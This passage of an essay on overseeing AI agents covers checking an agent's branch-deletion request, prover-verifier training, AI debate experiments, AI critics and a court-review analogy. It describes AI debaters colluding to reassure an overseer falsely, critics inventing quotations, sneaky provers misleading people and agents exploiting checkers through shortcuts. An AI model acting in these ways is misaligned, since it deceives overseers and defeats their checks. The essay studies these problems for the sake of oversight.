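Lean can't settle this dispute because the same proof would pass its check whether the authors discovered the idea or copied it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. A time-stamp can show who had a complete proof first, but not whose idea it was. The origin of the idea doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect who deserves credit and whether researchers can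 safely use a company's AI for unpublished work.

### Checking the branch deletion

The agent that wants to delete some branches offers three reasons, and each needs a different kind of check.

Git can check whether the branches are merged by listing those on the server whose changes are all in the main line. The overseer, or a program the overseer trusts, should fetch the server's current state and then run this test, because the agent's report that it ran the test would be another claim to trust. Some teams combine a branch's changes into a single new change when they merge it, and the test then wrongly reports the branch as unmerged. That mistake is fairly harmless because it only delays a safe deletion. A colleague might also add work to a branch between the test and the deletion, so the overseer can have Git delete a branch only if it hasn't changed since the test.

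The user can confirm that their request covers the branches on the server, which no command can establish. The question should be specific enough for the user to object to the details, such as "Should I delete these 14 branches from the shared server, including two that Priya created?" A yes to "Did you want me to clean up?" wouldn't show that the user agreed to delete those branches. A second AI model acting as overseer can look for the permission in the user's own messages, but it may have to ask when those are vague.

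The third reason, that nobody uses the branches any more, is partly a forecast that nobody will miss them. The overseer can check when someone last changed each branch and ask the people who worked on it, but these checks don't prove that none of them will want it next month. It is often better to make the forecast matter less. If the agent first saves a copy of every branch for 90 days, the overseer can rely on the claim that anyone who misses a branch can get it back, and can test that claim immediately by restoring one.

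Checking only the first kind of claim can still help a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 905 had convincing explanations, and 50 of those actions were bad. Suppose 30 of the 50 relied on a false claim that a command could test, and all the good actions passed the test. The overseer would then approve 875 actions, 20 of them bad, and the share of approved actions that were bad would fall from 5.5% to 2.3%.

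That improvement might not last if developers trained the agent on the overseer's decisions. Explanations with false testable claims would stop winning approval, so training would favor explanations that made fewer testable claims and relied more on forecasts. An overseer can resist this by deciding in advance which claims a deletion request must include and refusing any request that omits one.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

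Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to play two roles. They rewarded the larger model as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. They then retrained the verifier and repeated the process.

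Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check the solutions also judged the helpful prover's more accurately as training went on, even though the training had used only the small verifier. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

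The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, but its solutions were easier for people to check. This is a small version of Christiano's worry that an AI limited to actions its overseer understands will lose out to less cautious systems. The lower accuracy may be worth accepting if a mistake would do serious harm and the overseer couldn't otherwise find it.

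The method also requires training examples with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues could train the verifier because they knew which solutions were correct. Models trained only on a judge's approval, like those in later experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, can instead learn to exploit the judge. For actions like deletions, developers would have to collect cases whose outcomes they already knew and hope that the verifier also worked on new ones.

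### Meeting a specification and being good

A specification is an exact statement of what an action must or must not do. Suppose a company allows its agent to delete a branch from the server only if the main line contains all the branch's changes, nobody has touched it for 30 days, the user has named it, and a tested backup exists. A program could check evidence for each condition, so the agent's skill at persuasion would no longer matter. The deletion could still break the promise to the auditor, because none of the conditions covers it.

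The company can add a condition about promises to auditors only after someone has thought of it. Kallel and El Louadi describe the same problem in software, where a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification captures the security its users wanted.

The gap becomes more dangerous when an AI searches hard for something that will pass. A person who finds a one-line proof of a theorem will often suspect that the statement is wrong, but a search that stops at the first accepted proof doesn't check for this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case in which Lean accepted a group of AI agents' work on 34 of 71 tasks even though it relied on a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. An agent that tried thousands of commands against the company's four conditions might similarly find one that satisfied them all in a way nobody intended.

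A specification is most useful when the harm it must prevent is narrow and people can describe it exactly. Proof-carrying code could start with memory safety because it meets both conditions. "Don't destroy any work that exists nowhere else" comes fairly close to meeting them. "Do what is best for the team" is too broad and vague, so even if an agent proved it had met some formal version of that goal, the overseer would still have to judge whether the formal version was right.

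## Does it help to have an opponent attack the explanation?

A company can't write a rule for every reason an action might be wrong, but it can have a second AI look for the reason that applies in a particular case. This helps most when the second AI can point to evidence the overseer would have missed but can check.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a game between two AI systems with a human judge:

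1. Both systems receive a question or a proposed action, and each states its answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, each looking for the weakest point in what the other has claimed.
3. They stop at a fixed limit, or when one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind.
4. The judge decides which system gave the most useful true information, and that system wins.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Irving and colleagues intended it for training AI systems, which could then answer without debating. An overseer can also hold a debate before approving a particular action.

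Suppose one system argues that an agent may delete 14 branches and another argues that it may not. The opponent says the branch "tmp-payments" contains a change that the main branch lacks. The defender replies that a colleague combined that change with others when merging it, so Git wrongly reports it as missing. The opponent answers that the combined version left out one file, which handles refunds. The overseer looks for that file in the main branch and doesn't find it, so the opponent wins and the branches stay.

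The overseer has checked one file instead of 14 branches. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater that switches to a new argument concedes the old one, so a debate follows a single line of argument. Two colleagues discussing the deletion might have raised several objections, but one real flaw is enough to stop it.

If the file had been in the main line, the defender would have won, and the overseer would have had only indirect evidence about the other 13 branches: a strong opponent would have attacked one of them instead if it had found a better objection there. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the opponent is at finding objections. As with an agent's own explanation, the absence of an objection is reassuring only if a serious one would probably have come up. But an opponent has an incentive to look for objections because it wins by finding them, while an agent seeking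 approval gains nothing by looking.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how much a debate can achieve. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million of them.

Alice must say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her false total of 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks it. Bob can always win if Alice's total is wrong, so her best strategy is to give the right total.

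Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, gives a general version of this result. Suppose a judge can do only calculations whose length grows moderately with the length of the question (technically, in polynomial time). With one AI's help, the judge can also answer questions whose answers are easy to check once found, like the true-or-false formula in the previous section. With two debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

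In Go with a limit on the number of moves, for example, a novice can't tell whether a move is good but can count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move, even if finding it would take an impossible amount of computing, and that the judge is right about the last disputed point. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and say that the success of debate in practice depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which only experiments can establish.

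The debaters' objective also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers debaters that each try to limit their worst-case losses. In the worst case, the debater that responds can lose every round whatever it does, so every strategy counts as optimal, including a useless one. In one example, this leads to many wrong verdicts, but there are few if the debaters instead minimize regret, which is how much worse they do than they could have done in the same situation.

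### Experiments that hide the evidence from the judge

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time. An overseer who reads only an agent's explanation is in a similar position to a consultancy judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 900 words in the whole transcript. An earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used similar questions and compared human debaters with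 AI ones.

| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people argue, people judge | | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI argues, people judge | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI argues, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI argues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI debaters in the 2023 experiment were probably too weak to make debate useful. Judges rated them much worse than people at engaging with the other side's arguments (1.6 versus 2.5 on a five-point scale). By contrast, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time.

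Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing, much like the agent that submitted the best of four explanations. This made the judge less accurate with a single consultant but more accurate in debate, because a debater with the right answer gained more from the selection than a debater with the wrong one.

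In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael questions the result for consultancy because the AI judge was too trusting, believing the consultant about 90% of the time. In later work, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and others used a judge trained to be better calibrated, and they trained the debaters instead of only selecting their best arguments. Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate, and debate was the only method that clearly showed this effect.

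These gains depend on the debaters having a text that the judge can't see, and on the judge being able to trust quotations from it. Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the story and used a program to mark which quotations were genuine. They point out that without the program, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

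An overseer who sees only a command is in much the same position, since the agent can read the branches and the overseer hasn't read them. Debate could help if a trusted program verified the debaters' quotes from the branches. It would help less with a claim about what the user meant by "old," because there may be nothing to quote.

### Experiments that hide nothing

Debaters have a harder job when the judge already has the evidence, because they must improve the judge's reasoning instead of supplying missing facts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, programming and logic to the usual reading questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But on tasks where the judge had all the information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge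 answer alone. If a bad consultant makes the judge less accurate than having no help, debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs about the disease, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% after a consultancy.

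In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person saw only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of at most 100 words each.

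Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and went from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, so the final scores are the fairer comparison. Even 58% is not much better than tossing a coin. Combining several people's votes, and giving more weight to confident people, raised accuracy after a debate to 65%. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right.

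Debate did not reliably help AI judges in the same study. When the researchers planted no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma 3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaced human judges with a small, cheap model could therefore make the verdicts worse.

Debate also doesn't stop presentation from swaying judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tricks such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts about 9 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

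### Critics that only look for faults

A full debate may be unnecessary if the overseer mainly needs someone to look for mistakes. An agent could review its own explanation, but people, at least, are poor critics of their own arguments.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a trick like the one with the swapped photographs. People solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then evaluated arguments that they believed came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong, so they weren't merely being harsh to strangers.

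AI critics can help people find mistakes too. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed this for summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed it for computer code, though the critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. Critics may therefore not become more effective at finding agents' mistakes if the agents improve too.

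*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. The paper compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution without a critic.

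Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions without rejecting noticeably more of the correct ones. By contrast, when Cai and colleagues told judges to be conservative, the judges became generally stricter.

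According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections. Both conditions held in the three successful combinations and failed in the other two. In one of the failures, the judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct verdicts examined without a critic, but in only 31% with one. It had begun to summarize the argument instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

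The critic's first objection produced nearly all of the improvement over the full set of rounds, so a single criticism may be enough when an overseer wants a quick decision.

### Rewarding a critic for objections

Rewarding a critic for winning gives it an incentive to object even when nothing is wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw this in a 2026 experiment that trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it had learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems.

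When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again. So a reply may be worth including if the critic has learned to mislead the judge, even though it adds little when the critic is honest.

Without a limit on length, the critic won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, though a limit that short can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. With the limit in place, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded it for answers known to be right. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on.

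False objections matter more when most actions are good. Suppose a critic objects to 80 of the 100 bad actions in the usual 1,000, and to 180 of the 900 good ones. Only 31% of its 260 objections are then to bad actions. An overseer who refuses every action the critic objects to blocks 180 good ones. If the overseer can check each objection first, it can avoid most of these mistakes, but it has to make 260 checks. The critic should therefore be required to make objections specific enough to check, for example by naming the missing file.

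### When neither side can find the mistake

Sometimes an opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it when people debated physics questions before human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument from plausible steps, a few of them false, without knowing which ones.

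In their general method for doing this, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains enough undetected falsehoods to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is far harder. A dishonest debater could say that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easier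 than finding factors. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

Random checks don't help much with a long argument. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to contain one fatal error or none. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds them all correct, the chance that the argument has no error rises only from 50% to 53%, because an argument with one error would pass the same check 90% of the time.

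Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may be unable to give the real reason for its belief. An expert often reaches a conclusion using concepts and instincts that a layperson doesn't share, and then has to build a different, longer argument that the layperson can follow. That argument is a post-hoc rationalization even though the conclusion is right. A judge who accepted only arguments that gave the debater's real reason would therefore reject some honest experts.

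Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. The decision about Christiano's particle accelerator may be one of these, if the accelerator's safety depends on thousands of calculations that must all be right.

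### Estimating the risk instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, judges how likely its parts are to be true:

1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into smaller claims.
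2. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides it into still smaller claims.
4. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Most of Alice's reward comes from correctly saying in which direction Bob's estimates are wrong, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to challenge one claim and usually choose a true one. Now he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't pick out the false one either, so she will probably choose a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error in the same way again, he will be off by about one point in the next round. So she has little to gain from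 an obfuscated argument.

This protects the judge from bad arguments but can also defeat good ones. If a conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, Bob can make it look doubtful by giving each a slightly low estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a good argument to be stable. If each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance that this changes the conclusion must be no more than

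ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, ideally a small one. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works and 20 find that it doesn't. Even if nine of the 40 should have found the opposite, a majority of studies still support the drug. For this argument, ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs every one of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, so even a 0.1% chance of error in each step removes any assurance.

The guarantee also requires that:

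- an honest Alice can find a stable argument and knows whether each claim in it is true
- Bob can use somewhat more computing power than Alice
- the person is right about the last claim
- training finds the strategies that the theory describes

If Alice has a correct argument but can't make it stable, Bob can win and the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. An overseer using the method would still refuse some good actions, though it should approve fewer bad ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version's main theorem defined stability.

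Training may be the hardest condition to meet. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times she divides the argument, not counting the first. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, that minimum is 1/4,096, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Random variation in training could easily hide such a small advantage.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both roles on questions about long stories. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful, and did not become truthful. Guan and Hou argue that this happened because the theory's incentives don't match the way training works, and not only because of the models' size. But their model was very small, with about one billion parameters, so the experiment can't rule out that a more capable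 model would learn to play honestly.

### Opponents with the same blind spot

An opponent can't raise an objection that it doesn't know about. If neither debater has seen the company's promise to the auditor, the overseer may watch a thorough debate about merged branches and still approve a deletion that breaks the promise.

Debaters are more likely to share a false belief when they are copies of one model, as they were in most of these experiments. Suppose a critic normally finds 80 of 100 bad actions. If 60 of the 100 result from a false belief that the critic shares, such as that nobody uses branches with "tmp" in their names, it misses all 60 and finds 80% of the other 40, or 32. It then misses 68 bad actions instead of 20.

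Using a different model as the critic may not help enough. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small AI judges and found that the best judges made mostly the same mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. A critic with access to different information, such as the company's email, might therefore be more useful than one from another developer that reads the same files.

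Debaters might also collude. Irving and colleagues' game discourages this because one debater's gain is the other's loss, even over many games. But that argument applies to debaters that care only about winning. If both copies of a model had another goal that the deletion would serve, the opponent could raise a weak objection and let the defender answer it. The debate would then falsely reassure the overseer, which could be worse than having no opponent.

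Kenton and colleagues provide limited evidence that training can overcome a shared instruction to mislead. With the weaker judge, they told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to push the judge toward the wrong verdict. Training still raised the solver's accuracy to about the same peak as without these instructions. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge did worse. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that an instruction is easier to train away than an aim the model already has.

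An overseer can test for both problems by occasionally planting a bad action, such as deleting a branch with work that exists nowhere else, and seeing whether the opponent objects. An opponent that doesn't object is not much use, whether it failed to notice the mistake or deliberately withheld its objection. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the opponent is reliable, because a colluding opponent might recognize the planted actions and report only those.

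## How do courts judge decisions by the reasons officials give?

American courts usually review a federal agency's decision by examining the reasons the agency gave for it, because judges seldom know enough about the subject to judge the decision itself. Congress gives agencies power over specialized fields, such as air pollution or car safety. People who object to a decision can sue, and their lawyers attack the agency's reasons before a judge who may understand the subject less well than either side. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical pollution case.

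The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies must act, tells courts to set aside any action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Bolinder (2026) argues that a court should leave even an unwise-looking action alone if the agency has explained it and rationally connected it to the statute's purpose. Such a court will uphold some decisions it would not have made. This rule is close to explanation approval, although the court can also compare the explanation with the evidence the agency had.

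### An agency has to win on its own reasons

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company that owned water and power utilities needed the Commission's approval to reorganize. While the Commission was considering the company's proposals, the managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan, those shares would have become stock in the new company, worth about $1.16 million at book value.

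The Commission accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other investors, and ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such principle. By then the Commission was making a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that its long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The Court agreed that the Commission had broad powers to protect investors, but sent the case back because the Commission had not relied on this argument when it made its decision.

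Appeals courts are more lenient with lower courts than with agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, the appeals court upholds it, because its judges can supply the right one themselves. But they can't supply a policy judgment that Congress left to an agency, or a finding of fact that only a jury may make. The Court added that judges can't review a decision unless they know what considerations led to it. An agency that followed Lord Mansfield's advice to decide promptly and never give reasons would therefore risk having its decisions set aside.

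Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the Commission's reasons were already clear and the Court was merely making it "use more words." The outcome gave his view some support, since the Commission reached the same result again and the Supreme Court upheld it in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947.

### A highway through a park

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision for which the official had given no reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a 342-acre park in Memphis. The highway would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Congress allowed federal funding for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary did not say why he thought the project met those conditions.

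When residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended the decision with sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The lower courts accepted these statements, but the Supreme Court rejected them because they were after-the-fact rationalizations and were not the full record of what the Secretary had in front of him when he decided. It told the trial court to examine that record and ask whether the Secretary had considered the relevant factors and whether he had made a clear error of judgment.

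The statute determines which factors are relevant and how much they count. A route through a park is nearly always cheaper, since the public already owns the land and nobody has to leave their home. If cost and disruption counted as much as preserving parkland, the Court reasoned, Congress would have had no need to pass the law. The Secretary could approve the route only if the alternatives presented unusual problems. Even if the park route was cheaper and the Secretary chose it for that reason, that might not be enough to justify approval.

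The Court allowed some late explanations. If the record didn't show what the Secretary had considered, the trial court could question the officials or let the Secretary write out his reasons, as long as it viewed those reasons critically. But if officials explained their decision when they made it, a court needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior before it may question them about their thinking.

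### Seatbelts and airbags

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983) gives the standard list of ways an explanation can fail. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence it had
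4. gave an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion or the agency's expertise

The agency must also show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made."

In 1977, the federal car-safety agency ordered manufacturers to fit new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers would be able to permanently detach most of those belts. The agency said it could no longer predict that the rule would make many more people wear belts. Since the rule would cost about $1 billion, the agency repealed the entire rule.

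The clearest failure was of the second kind. If detachable belts don't work, an obvious response is to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but its statement did not mention that option. In court, the industry's lawyers suggested reasons for rejecting it, including problems with small cars and public hostility. The Supreme Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them itself. All nine justices agreed on this part.

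The third test applies to belts that drivers can't detach. The agency feared that people would hate them as they had hated an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened. But these belts don't interfere with starting the car, and the Court saw no basis for treating the two alike. It agreed with the lower court that the evidence was against the agency's prediction.

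The agency did better on the first test. The Court said the agency was right to consider cost, although Congress wanted safety to come first. The Court also did not call any of the agency's reasons too implausible to come from an expert.

The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The agency had argued that reconnecting a detached belt takes the same kind of effort as fastening an ordinary one. The majority replied that an automatic belt keeps working once someone has reconnected it, while an ordinary belt needs fastening on every trip. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and they might simply leave an automatic one connected. The majority said the agency had to address that possibility. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, so the justices disagreed about the same explanation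 even though they had a published list of tests for judging it.

The majority left one question to the agency as a matter for experts: whether surveys of people who owned cars with automatic belts applied to other drivers. The surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in those cars, but the owners weren't typical, and their cars wouldn't start with the belts unfastened. Later courts seem to have made a similar distinction. The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* describes a study of more than 300 appeals court decisions from the 1990s involving the Environmental Protection Agency. Courts were reluctant to overrule the agency on questions of degree, and declined to second-guess it when a case depended on whether its data or its opponents' data were adequate.

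### Reasons that came nine months late

DACA, a policy adopted in 2012, let certain people who had come to the United States as children work and protected them from deportation. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it because, she said, it was unlawful. The Trump administration told the public that the law left it no real choice and that Congress should fix the problem.

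A trial court found the legal argument inadequately explained and gave the department time to explain it better. In June 2018, the new Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the argument at greater length and added policy reasons, such as that DACA encouraged illegal immigration. She wrote that she would end DACA whether or not the courts thought it lawful. However, she left Duke's decision in place instead of making a new one.

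In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider Nielsen's new reasons. It then struck down Duke's decision because she had treated ending DACA as legally required, when the department was free to keep protecting these people from deportation, which was the core of the policy.

The reasoning in *Chenery* doesn't fully explain this result. It keeps lawyers and judges from making a choice that belongs to the agency, but this choice was Nielsen's because she ran the agency. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this objection in dissent and predicted that the department would relabel and reissue her memorandum, achieving only delay.

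In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, Eidelson (2021) argues that the majority in the DACA case was protecting the public's ability to hold the administration responsible. (Eidelson had helped represent some of the people who challenged the decision to end DACA.) People judge officials partly by their reasons, as with the Chancellor who taxed sugary drinks to help her husband's company. They have reason to judge an administration differently if it ends DACA by choice than if it does so because the law requires it.

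The public was paying attention when the administration gave its first reason for ending DACA. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers for the week after Nielsen's memorandum and found no mention of it. If the Court had accepted the memorandum, the administration could have won by defending the end of DACA as a choice, after telling voters that it had no choice. A new decision would have forced it to defend that choice in public.

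Eidelson takes seriously the objection that hardly anyone reads these documents and that few people vote on a single policy. He replies that journalists, members of Congress and interest groups do read them, and that presidents care what people think of them between elections too. This reply is strongest for decisions as prominent as DACA. For a technical rule that nobody outside an industry has heard of, Eidelson has to rely mostly on the argument from *Chenery*.

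Another, more practical argument for refusing late reasons is that officials have an incentive to think a decision through beforehand if they know that only their original reasons will count. Reasons that lawyers collect afterwards show that someone can defend the decision, but not that anyone weighed the alternatives before it was made. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the original reasons were the real ones. In 2019 the Court found that the reason the government gave when it decided to add a citizenship question to the census was a pretext.

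### After the agency loses

A court that rejects an agency's reasons usually sends the matter back to the agency, which lawyers call a remand. The agency may often make the same decision again with a better explanation. In *State Farm*, Rehnquist said the agency could still repeal the entire rule if it could give a rational explanation. Sometimes the court leaves the agency's action in force in the meantime.

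Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, observed that scholars who propose reforms of judicial review usually assume that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. The outcomes of the well-known cases differ. The Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result a second time, but the car-safety rule changed. The Secretary of Transportation issued a new version in 1984 that phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, according to the Justice Department's brief in a later case, *Geier v. American Honda*.

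The outcome for DACA is the most surprising of the three. The government had told the Supreme Court that there was no basis for thinking its position might change, and Kavanaugh believed it. But in July 2020, the administration left the policy in place for the time being for everyone already in the program, although it cut each grant of protection from two years to one. Eidelson thinks the prospect of having to take responsibility for the decision may have changed it, but allows that the politics may have shifted for other reasons.

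Three famous cases cast doubt on one common shortcut, though they aren't a fair sample of remands. Eidelson cites research by Nicholas Bagley showing that every federal appeals court sometimes upholds a badly reasoned decision when it is confident that the agency would make the same decision again. This saves time when the court is right, but in the DACA case, a court relying on the government's own prediction would have been wrong, and hundreds of thousands of people would have lost their protection.

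A better explanation on the second attempt is also weaker evidence than it looks. By then the agency has read an opinion listing what the first explanation lacked, so it can write the new one to satisfy the judges. The remand has improved the decision if the agency reconsidered it, but Black's complaint about more words applies if the agency only filled the gaps, and the two cases may look much the same on paper. However, opponents can challenge the new reasons in court, and a reason the evidence contradicts is still hard to defend.

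### The price of giving reasons

Black also warned in 1943 that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae." Caputo argues that something like this has happened. Courts and Congress asked for records and reasons so that outsiders could oversee experts, but the requirements piled up, and agencies now produce what Caputo calls defensive documentation. The results include delay, expense and a government that the public finds harder to follow.

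Caputo's example is a recent revision of the national air-quality limit for fine particles. The agency took three years to change that one number. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to answer every objection at length, because it can't add the answer later. But some of the time must have gone into the science, and public comments may be worth reading regardless of any lawsuit.

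Long explanations can make an official's reasons harder to check. A judge who could test five important claims in a short statement may not find them in 200 pages, and the public is even less likely to find them.

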